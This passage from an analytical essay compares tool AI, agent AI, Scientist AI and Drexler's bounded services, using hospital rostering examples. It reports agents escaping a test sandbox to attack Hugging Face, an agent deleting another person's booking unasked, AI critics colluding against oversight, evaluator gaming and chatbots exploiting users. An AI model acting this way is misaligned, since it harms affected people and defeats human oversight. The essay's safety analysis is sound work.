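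But most of these choices happen inside a computation. A solver that concentrates on the promising parts of its search still displays a roster and stops, so it remains a tool by Karnofsky's definition. The argument counts against tools only where a better answer needs new observations of the world, such as trying a shift pattern on one ward for a month. Even then, a tool could recommend the trial and wait for permission. If people agree, the disadvantage is delay, which the commercial argument already covers.

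Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so its options include everything a tool can do. Where acting helps, it can do better, and where acting doesn't help, it can do equally well. If T is the set of options open to the tool and G the larger set open to the agent, then

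max U over G ≥ max U over T

The inequality is correct, but it describes the best possible agent. A real agent has to learn when not to act, and Gwern adds that it must have enough data to learn this and plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. An agent that doesn't meet these conditions may do worse than a simple tool.

The larger weakness is that U is a score, which can miss harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's best roster saves $20,000 and does $2,000 of hidden harm. An agent could instead cancel a contract for emergency staff without asking, which saves $50,000 and does $60,000 of hidden harm. The agent scores $30,000 higher but leaves the hospital $28,000 worse off than the tool would. Because an agent has more options, it has more ways to earn a misleading score. So the proof helps explain why a manager who sees only the score would buy an agent, but it doesn't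 show that agents give people better results.

### When the best advice is to build an agent

People could resist this pressure, approve every plan themselves, and still end up with an agent, because a plan they approve may be to create one. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is intelligent, fast and possibly able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, the top-ranked plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

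This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might copy the tool's software into a larger system, or have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. The word "want" in the title is used loosely, since the argument requires only a ranking of plans.

One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do something and stop would not create agents that carry on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan, stop, and leave behind a suggestion to build an agent. He is right, but a person still has to accept the suggestion. An open suggestion is easy to refuse, so the main concern is disguised ones. Armstrong was confident of the conclusion only for a toy setup, and said that working out how far it applies to the real world would take much longer. It doesn't apply to a solver that can output only rosters, because such a solver can't suggest building an agent, but a planner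 that can output any text lacks this protection.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, tells a similar story about a language model. The model has no memory between calls, no goals beyond answering well, and only enough depth for about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to implement each idea, and runs all the code.

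In the main version, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, but in the alternative version, the user runs it. The script might crash or place a lot of annoying orders, but it might also grow into many programs that call the model, keep records, improve one another and pursue paperclips without limit. Nobody trained the model to do this, and it had no hidden motive. It gave a good answer to the question, and that answer led to an agent because agents are an effective way to get things done. The essay concludes that the danger lies in very good answers to general questions rather than in the agents those answers tend to use.

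One commenter objects that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and rejects the idea that agency and optimization power are independent. The criticism is fair for the second half of the story, where each step is possible but nothing shows that the whole sequence is likely. The first half requires only that a model can write a script that calls a model, and that the script is a sensible reply.

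In both versions the outcome depends on whether someone runs the code. A person who reads the script first can decide not to run it, but a supervisor that automatically executes whatever its tools return has turned those tools into agents.

### What has happened since

The language models of the early 2020s didn't fit either side's expectations. They could discuss almost any subject and left it to their readers to act, much as Karnofsky had imagined. However, they had no separate steps for scoring options and displaying them, and nobody could easily read their reasoning. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. But these models became broadly capable by predicting text, with little sign of lasting goals. Gwern was struck by how well one of them, GPT-3, could play the part of an agent after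 training only on prediction.

Developers then began turning them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users and excitement among investors. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could watch a task once and learn to plan similar ones.

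The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks such agents can complete on their own by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures don't show how much of the market for advice agents have taken, and the same models still answer questions for people who act on the answers themselves. But a company has much more reason to delegate a three-day job than a one-hour job.

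Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe AI as moving from chatbots that answer one step at a time to agents that receive a goal and decide how to reach it. They report that during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI that year, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of these agents joined the attack. At a minute per item, one person would need more than half a year of full-time work to read all the messages and files. Reviewing agents at this scale is the bottleneck that Gwern described.

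A smaller incident shows the value of the display step more clearly. An Australian man asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. That moved its user to third. He hadn't asked it to remove anyone and told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. A tool would have shown him the loophole and let him decide whether to use it.

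Yudkowsky and Gwern were right about the commercial question, because the leading companies moved beyond systems that only advise. Karnofsky had thought reckless programmers might race to build agents against conventional wisdom, but building them became the industry's ordinary business plan. He was right, however, that very general AI could first arrive as a system that only displayed answers. Gwern's claim that agents would also be more intelligent has a mixed record, since prediction on fixed data went further than his argument would suggest.

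This counts against premise 4, that people will not replace the two-layer arrangement with a single strong agent. Buyers gave up a human check for speed and convenience, and they might give up a supervisor's mildness for the same reasons. But the evidence is indirect, because agents displaced a product that couldn't act at all, whereas a mild supervisor does act. The evidence does not yet show how much customers would pay for the last few percent of optimization.

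### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a tool comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In June 2025 he launched the organization LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only estimate probabilities.

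Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail:

1. *Label the data.* Software rewrites each source as a statement that is definitely true. "This product is safe" becomes "the company said on this date that its product is safe". Direct measurements and proofs count as facts.
2. *Train a predictor.* It learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the evidence. When it explains why a company called its product safe, it has to consider whether the product really is safe, so it learns to estimate facts as well as what people would say.
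3. *Ignore consequences in training.* The data are fixed, and no training signal depends on what happens after anyone uses a prediction.
4. *Check before release.* Surrounding software asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. Above a threshold, it withholds the answer.

The third step is the main difference from Karnofsky's tool. Karnofsky assumed that software not instructed to maximize anything in the world would have no incentive to mislead. Training can create such an incentive without anyone specifying it, for example by rewarding answers that people like. If the training process never rewards a prediction for its effects, the predictor should have no incentive to influence events through its predictions.

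The safety argument then bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause the specified harm with too high a probability despite the check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound has the same form as a quantilizer's guarantee, with random predictors as the base distribution and C as the cap. But a quantilizer's cap holds by construction, while Bengio and colleagues can only argue that C and R are small. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which training does not directly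 favor. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

### Which objections the newer proposals meet

Scientist AI handles the cheapest-cure example well. When asked how likely a patient is to recover, its predictor gains nothing from choosing a figure that drives the patient to despair. Some predictions can still be self-fulfilling. If a patient would die after hearing "you will die" and recover after hearing "you will recover", both forecasts are accurate. The software around the predictor then chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can inspect, instead of leaving the choice to the predictor.

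It partly addresses the worry about explanations that people can't follow. The Explainer component puts the propositions behind a conclusion into ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability, so an argument that merely sounds good should show up as inconsistent. The same paper concedes that the network might hold knowledge it can't put into words, which would never appear in an explanation.

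The Rubik's Cube point remains unresolved. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would generate hypotheses, design experiments, and learn from data it simulates itself, as Go programs learned from games they had generated. But by then researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labeling software but gives no algorithm that meets them. Because the training data are fixed, the system can't learn from new observations until the next training run, which loses some of the advantage that Gwern describes.

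The design also does not prevent people from building agents. The 2025 proposal explains that a user could easily build one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding back the results. The 2026 safety argument excludes agents built around the predictor from its scope, along with deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

Bengio and his coauthors respond to the commercial pressure by using the tool alongside agents. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the surrounding software then allows the patch, blocks it or asks a person. A machine check takes much less time than a human one, so it eases Gwern's bottleneck. It doesn't make the agent a milder optimizer, and companies still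 have to be willing to accept the refusals.

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who lead the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, want governments to change the incentives. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the law should stop developers from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, and that tools without this combination could provide most of the benefits people hope for. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) similarly argues that governments that see AI as a race should compete over controllable tools and hold those tools to binding safety standards. Such rules answer the argument from competition because they remove the advantage a company would gain by building riskier systems than its rivals, but they work only if they reach every serious competitor. Bengio and colleagues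 likewise see global coordination as the only way out of the race, and hope that safer ways of getting the benefits would make coordination easier.

Aguirre draws the line in a different place from Karnofsky. Karnofsky would call a self-driving car an agent because it acts on its own, but the car is too narrow to combine all three of Aguirre's properties. A supervisor that runs a hospital is both autonomous and general, so it would have to stay below Aguirre's limit on intelligence. Mildness alone would not satisfy that rule, since a highly intelligent agent can aim for a good enough result and still be capable of far more.

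## General intelligence as a set of bounded services

Aguirre's rule limits how intelligent a hospital supervisor may be, because a single system would be both general and autonomous. Eric Drexler's alternative is to have no such system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS), a large collection of limited systems that can together do any task, although none can do every task alone. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler favored atomically precise manufacturing over tiny machines that copy themselves.

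### What counts as a service

A service performs a task for a client, which can be a person or another program, and delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's main example of a service is translation, which shows that a system can have very broad knowledge and a very narrow job. A translator may need to know a great deal about medicine, history and human motives to translate well, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

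A roster solver that takes a list of nurses and returns a roster within an hour is a service, but a program that keeps the wards staffed by any available means is not, because its task has no end.

A collection of services becomes general when it can also make new ones. Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments, and none of its services can do this. One service asks the managers how they will use the predictions, another proposes designs, others build and test a candidate, and another checks how well it works in practice. If these services can handle any request, the collection can acquire any ability. The services that build new ones can also build one another's replacements.

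AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate it one task at a time. Progress could then become very fast without any program rewriting itself. CAIS is therefore not a plan for slowing AI down. Drexler expects it to bring ordinary harms, such as failures, abuse and economic disruption, sooner than people think.

### Separating learning from performing

Drexler thinks people mix up two abilities when they use the word "intelligent" for both a child who learns quickly and an expert who does the work well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems.

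Software developers routinely separate training a model from running it, and the version they release can stay fixed. A hospital can test a version of its roster service and know that the same version will be running next month. A separate development service can combine the experience of many hospitals, train a better version and test it before release.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this answers the usual worry, which he says is mostly about systems that learn or plan while they work (Shah 2019, a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*). A model with fixed parameters can do both if it has an external memory. For example, a roster model might take notes on each month's complaints and read them before drawing up the next roster. After a year it could behave quite differently, even though nobody had retrained it.

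Developers could erase a system's notes after each task. A roster solver would work almost as well without them, but a supervisor needs a record of the commitments made to the nurses last month. It is therefore hardest to keep tasks separate in the supervisor, the system with the broadest reach.

### When the parts optimize and the whole does not

According to a standard theorem of decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Drexler argues that a system made of such agents doesn't necessarily act as a single maximizer, though many people in AI safety assumed it would.

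The theorem may be largely uninformative about a single service. A program that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can reveal inconsistent preferences. A group of services can make inconsistent choices even when each member is consistent. For example, in a standard case from voting theory, this can happen when three services rank three rosters and the hospital compares the rosters two at a time by majority vote.

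| Service | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage cost | A | B | C |
| Fatigue | B | C | A |
| Fairness | C | A | B |

Roster A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can rank the rosters in a cycle. Drexler adds a more practical difference, that a client can consult one service and then ask its competitor for a second opinion.

The argument shows only that a group of optimizers need not be a maximizer. A group without a utility function can still do damage and push steadily in one direction. If all three services ranked the cheapest roster first, for example, that roster would win every vote.

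### The agency architecture

Drexler has since described how services could manage large, consequential projects. The word "agency" in his "agency architecture" refers to an organization, like a space agency. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, takes the pattern from human institutions, which sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved. A hospital preparing for a busy winter might use it as follows, with invented details:

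1. *Competing systems propose plans.* One suggests agency nurses, another suggests postponing routine surgery, and a third suggests sharing staff with a nearby hospital.
2. *Critics compare the plans.* One critic finds that sharing staff would add an hour of travel to night shifts. Another finds that postponing surgery would break a waiting-time rule.
3. *People choose.* The managers read the plans and the criticisms, and decide to book agency nurses.
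4. *Specialized systems carry out the tasks.* A booking system gets $40,000, a list of approved agencies and a deadline. A roster solver gets the nurses' names, the work rules and an hour of computing time.
5. *Monitors report.* They track overtime, sick leave and patient safety, and the managers revise the plan if something goes wrong.

None of these systems has to be mild. The planners can search hard for good plans, and the critics can search just as hard for flaws. A satisficing supervisor limits how hard one agent pursues its goal, whereas Drexler limits the decisions each part can make, the resources it can use and the information it can access. This avoids the difficult problem of building an agent that stays mild.

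The drawback is that people have to keep making the choice in the third step. If they hand it to an AI supervisor, the hospital is back to the two-layer arrangement and needs the supervisor to be mild, though the supervisor would at least be choosing among plans that critics had examined. A budget also limits only spending, so the booking system could still use its $40,000 to sign a contract that commits the hospital to a bad agency for years.

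The architecture also depends on how developers score the planners. Suppose a plan is worth V if the managers adopt it, and they adopt it with probability p. If developers score plans by p × V, a planner can raise its score by being more persuasive. In a hypothetical case, a plan worth $50,000 that has a 90% chance of adoption after a misleading pitch scores $45,000, while an honestly presented plan worth $80,000 with a 50% chance scores $40,000. Drexler's 2019 report proposes scoring plans by V alone, meaning their expected results if people adopt them. The second plan then scores higher, and persuading the managers doesn't raise a planner's score.

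Estimating V requires care because if managers accept risky plans only in quiet months, the records will make risky plans look safer than they are. Drexler also warns that competition for customers may favor systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice, which would reward persuasion again.

### Whether bounded tasks remove the incentive to gain resources

An agent with open-ended goals has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Drexler accepts this but argues that it doesn't apply to bounded services. A translation system whose only goal is to translate the current sentence has no use for more power next year.

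The bounds have to cover time and resources as well as subject matter. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. This goal sets no limit on the effort spent, even though chess is a very narrow subject.

Deadlines help because they discourage a service from seeking resources or power that would take too long to pay off. Suppose a staffing service could spend two hours getting administrator access to the hospital's computers, which would then save it ten minutes a day. It would break even after 12 days, so the effort would be pointless for a one-day task but would save a net three hours over a 30-day task. If getting access took only five minutes, it would be worthwhile even for the one-day task. Shah's summary notes that a bounded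 service may still pursue such subgoals when they help before the task ends.

Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a system safer by narrowing what it can do. A race car, built for speed, has no room for a busload of people. Similarly, optimizing a service for speed and low resource use should remove abilities that its task doesn't require, including the ability to make elaborate plans. This works if the objective penalizes both resource use and unintended effects on people. Computing time is easy to penalize, but someone has to identify unintended effects before the objective can penalize them.

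A harder case is a service whose output is a plan. Drexler discusses an example by MIRI's Nate Soares in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Drexler replies that medical research consists of several tasks, including running experiments, modeling biology, allocating money and treating patients, and that laws and institutions already require people to oversee much of it. Different services could do these tasks without any of them having "cure cancer" as its goal.

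In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone gave the whole goal to a planning service. The service could finish on time, stay within its computing budget, and still return a plan that cures cancer by causing human extinction. Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. He thought this would make them easier to find and fix, and that people could ask for a plan that interprets the goal sensibly. But Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who has the service write the plan for machines and lets them carry it out directly.

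That possibility affects how long the world would have services before it had general agents. Drexler thinks people could use advanced services to prepare defenses against dangerous agents. Dai saw no reason to expect enough time for this, since someone could combine services into an agent as soon as the services existed. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that general agents would be harder to build, but agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

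### Whether opposed roles prevent collusion

The second step of the agency architecture is useless if the critics cooperate with the planners. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier:

- There are only a few systems.
- They have similar histories and objectives.
- They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do.
- The scheme can succeed even if some of them refuse to join.

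He instead recommends using many different systems, with different information and no memory of earlier cases, and several critics, any one of which can expose a bad plan. He argues that developers would want most of this anyway, because varied proposals and independent criticism lead to better answers.

The benefit depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose each of five critics misses a particular danger 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it only one time in 100,000. But if they all run on the same model, and a flaw in that model makes them fail together 5% of the time, the hospital can't get the miss rate below 5% by adding more critics built on that model. This can happen without any collusion, and giving critics an incentive to find faults doesn't help when none of them can recognize the fault.

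Having many agents doesn't guarantee safety either. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents didn't join the attack on Hugging Face, but they failed to prevent it. The agents could exchange messages, and the attack didn't need all of them, so at least two of the conditions that favor collusion were present. In the agency architecture, one dissenting critic can make a difference because the managers hear from it directly. Designers have to protect that channel and prevent the services from communicating in other ways. This takes deliberate work, so Drexler's list of conditions is more convincing than his claim that people can "readily" avoid collusion.

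### Whether the whole can act as an agent

Drexler agrees that a system of services can tend toward the same things a power-seeking agent would pursue. The world economy, for example, acquires resources and improves its technology, although nobody is in charge of it. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word biologists use for the way plants grow toward light, and argues that they don't amount to a will.

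A group of services can drift toward harm even if nothing in it intends to. Suppose the hospital tries eight versions of its roster service every month, keeps the one with the lowest wage bill, and has developers base the next eight on it. Each round applies 3 bits of pressure, so a year can apply up to 36 bits, even though each service works for only an hour at a time. No service plans beyond its own roster, but the hospital gets steadily better at cutting things that the wage bill doesn't measure. Drexler says unintended agent-like behavior in groups of services needs further study.

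Ngo is more concerned about the overseer, the system that coordinates the services. Combining services for unfamiliar work would require a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out complex plans might take a very long time. If the overseer had its own goals, it could use the services to achieve them. This overseer closely resembles the supervisor in the two-layer arrangement. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how well the divided version could compete.

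Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

But Drexler doubts that competition will force people to give up strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a busy manager can pick one quickly. This argument is more convincing for a winter staffing plan than for moving nurses between wards fifty times a shift. And a manager who picks by instinct from AI-written options isn't providing much oversight.

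Some people will want open-ended agents in any case. Drexler describes a system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make that happen. Services make such an agent easier to build, since they can help build agents. Drexler expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

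### Whether divided systems can compete

Ngo summarizes his objections as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, and less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. When writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

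Shah makes a similar argument from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task outperformed systems built from separate parts. He expected collections of services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one.

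Drexler replies that broad ability depends on specialization, in machines as well as in human organizations. He cites a translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and learned to send each sentence fragment to a few of them. The experts started with the same design and specialized during training.

This example also supports Ngo's argument that the most efficient divisions of work may be ones people can't understand. Nobody assigned the experts their specialties, which were peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning rather than recognizable jobs. CAIS requires each service to have a known task, since people can't set sensible bounds on a job they can't describe.

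### How far AI development has moved this way

In January 2026 Drexler wrote that AI development had continued in the direction he described. He said that systems with several components had become dominant, orchestration had become central, and "agentic" software was organizing work on particular tasks instead of pursuing goals of its own. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of his own essays and a 2024 statement from Berkeley researchers that the best results increasingly come from multi-component systems.

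Some newer designs fit the pattern. A 2025 proposal called "expert orchestration" would use judge models to assess what other models do well and routers to send each request to a suitable one. In an insurance design from September 2026, the orchestrator checks whether results are admissible and does not optimize directly.

A hospital supervisor could work like the insurance orchestrator by checking each roster against the work rules and the budget. Its designers could test it on thousands of past rosters, which would be much easier than testing a general planner. However, restraining the supervisor this way doesn't necessarily make the result mild. If it accepts every roster that follows the rules, it will accept the cheapest one if that roster follows them. These designs also don't show how often companies build systems this way.

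The biggest change since 2019 is that individual systems have become much broader. Drexler had expected broad abilities to come from combining relatively narrow systems, and he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 a month after his report, and its successors can translate, write software and answer medical questions. He has since acknowledged that language models significantly weaken his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though he doesn't consider them decisive.

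Drexler's more recent view is that general models can fill specialized roles. The description of his June 2025 essay in *AI Prospects* includes the line "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." This is a reasonable reply about how work is organized. A surgeon who can also fly a plane works only as a surgeon in the operating room, and a general model with one task, a small budget and no other access performs a bounded service.

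But a model in a narrow role keeps its other abilities. The comparison with race cars and buses fails here, because a general model that criticizes rosters may also be able to write software and persuade people. A planner and its critics may be the same model with different instructions, and such similarity makes collusion easier. Companies also have less reason to divide a day's work among services when one model can complete it alone, as Ngo and Shah predicted.

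A narrow solver can't negotiate with an agency or rewrite the payroll system, even if someone connects it to them by mistake, but a general model in the same role might do both. Keeping the general model to its task depends much more on its training and on the permissions, budgets and connections that people give it.

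## What makes a task or domain bounded

A conventional roster solver and a general model that only draws up rosters both have a bounded task, but in different senses of the word. Premise 2, that designers can confine strong search to a bounded domain, is much safer in some of these senses than in others. The proposals run together at least five:

- *Subject matter.* The system works on one kind of problem, such as rosters or chess positions.
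- *Knowledge.* The system has no information about the world outside the problem. A chess engine contains nothing about the computer it runs on or the people watching the game.
- *Actions.* The system can produce only one kind of output, such as a roster, and can't send messages or run programs.
- *Time and resources.* The search ends after a fixed time or amount of computing, as Drexler's definition of a service requires.
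- *Score.* A program can work out how good an answer really is from information inside the problem, without waiting to see what the answer does in the world.

A roster solver that holds the password to the payroll system has a narrow subject but a wide range of possible actions. A chatbot that discusses only smoking has a narrow subject and produces only text, but nobody can judge its advice without knowing what people do after reading it. The reverse case is a thought experiment called Sumerian Containment, which Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* lists among related ideas. Developers train a scientist AI on research translated into Sumerian, and a weaker program translates its answers into English only if they concern medicine. The scientist AI may know a lot about all of science, but very little of that can reach anyone.

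Limits on knowledge and actions make it hard for a system to do harm outside its task, such as altering the payroll data. A complete score protects against Goodhart's law, because if the score leaves nothing out, searching harder only finds better answers. A narrow subject provides neither protection by itself.

### From chess engines to persuasion

The table orders seven cases from cleanest to least clean. It leaves out time and resources because designers can set a budget for any of the cases.

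| Case | Outside knowledge | Output | Can a program compute how good the answer is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | None | A move | Yes, the rules decide who wins |
| Proof search with a checker | Often broad | A proof | Yes, for the statement as written |
| AlphaEvolve | Broad | Programs | As well as the evaluator captures the aim |
| Protein design | None to broad | A sequence | Partly, but someone has to test it in a lab |
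| Roster solver | Very little | A roster | Wage cost yes, fatigue and safety no |
| Security evaluation | Broad | Commands to computers | Success at the test yes, damage elsewhere no |
| Persuasion | Broad, including psychology | Words | No, it depends on people's reactions |

In chess, winning is the whole aim, so nobody has to worry that an engine's brilliant move does hidden harm. Proving theorems is nearly as bounded. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step mechanically, so a strange thousand-page proof is as trustworthy as a short one. The formal statement may still not mean what mathematicians intended, so someone has to read it, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

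According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, AI results in theoretical computer science need a computer check or an expert to certify them. Experts are a weaker safeguard, because a search for proofs that satisfy an expert may find wrong proofs that look convincing.

In protein design, software can predict how well a candidate will bind to its target, but only a lab test can confirm the prediction, and even a successful test doesn't show what the protein would do in a patient after five years. Mateusz considers a similar case, an AI that searches for drugs, and suggests biasing the search toward drugs that people have already tested. This makes unusual but excellent options harder to find, as a quantilizer's base distribution does.

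The roster solver is clean in every sense except the score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, describes two ways a score can fail even when people have thought of everything they want. If the score adds up several sub-scores, the search may raise one and ignore the rest. If the score subtracts a penalty for broken rules, the search may break them whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose a roster earns one point per dollar saved and loses 100 points for each skipped rest day. If skipping a rest day saves $150, every skipped day adds 50 points. The guide recommends a much larger penalty.

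A narrow task can lead an agent to take broad actions even if the agent has no broad ambition. In a security evaluation, an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the same skills can help it break the limits of the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had only a limited evaluation task. In its June progress report, METR (2026) had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to, though it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

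Persuasion comes last because the system can raise its score by influencing the people who score it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open language models to satisfy simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded short-sighted advice that would harm them later. In one example, a 23-year-old who hoped to work in fashion asked about smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot answered "Go for it!", but it suggested healthier ways of managing stress to a cautious new parent.

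Larger models exploited gameable users less when the chatbot had the role of a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when it was a general assistant (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the setup, including the therapist role and whether the model had to infer a user's weakness from the way they wrote. The users were simulated, so the results don't show how often this happens with real people, but they show that a system can learn to exploit particular users even when its only action is to write a reply.

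### How AlphaEvolve divides the work

AlphaEvolve is a good test of premise 2 because it combines a general model with a strong, narrow search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system, and Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how they used it in mathematics:

1. *People define the problem.* They write a description, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that gives each result a numerical score.
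2. *General models write code.* Google's Gemini models take some of the best programs so far and rewrite them. The faster model tries many ideas, and the more powerful one contributes deeper suggestions.
3. *The programs search.* In the mode that the mathematicians mostly used, each program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of candidates.
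4. *The evaluator selects.* It scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round.

Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

In one problem, the task was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. The points come from a p × p × p grid whose edges wrap around, where p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

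p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. When p is 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator could test only some primes, so the claim about all of them needed a proof. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived proofs for constructions like this one, and in one case a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand. So even within one problem, the clean boundary that a checker provides can run out as the work gets harder.

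Newer results divide the work in similar ways. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can get before certain patterns become unavoidable. A network without those patterns proves such a bound, and a program can check the network by searching it for them. The system has also helped mathematicians solve several problems posed by Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, one of those mathematicians, says it quickly tests proposed inequalities for counterexamples, which makes it easier for people to find rigorous proofs. Here the tool supplies examples and people do the general reasoning.

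The weak point is the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere might test it at only a few thousand points. A strong search can then find a function that is positive at all those points and negative between them. A mathematician who spots this can tighten the test and run the search again.

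Preparing a problem took the mathematicians a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. If mathematicians need that long to specify what they want from a formula, a hospital will probably need longer to specify what it wants from a roster.

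A complete score also doesn't limit what people do with the answer. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to carry out part of Gemini's computations, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The score was for speed, which a computer could measure, yet the result helped build the models that write AlphaEvolve's programs.

### When the searcher is a general model

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones, but AlphaEvolve benefits from the most capable models. On one fairly easy problem, running a weak model many times was the cheapest option and beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the weak model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Designers therefore have a reason to use the broadest models on the hardest problems.

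When a general model is used in a narrow role, the bounds lie outside the model. In AlphaEvolve, the bounds are the evaluator and the software that decides what happens to each program. That software has to run code written by a general model, so it must keep the code from accessing the network, the evaluator and the record of scores. Otherwise, the system's actions are open-ended, even if its problem is narrow.

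### The Bounded AI conjecture

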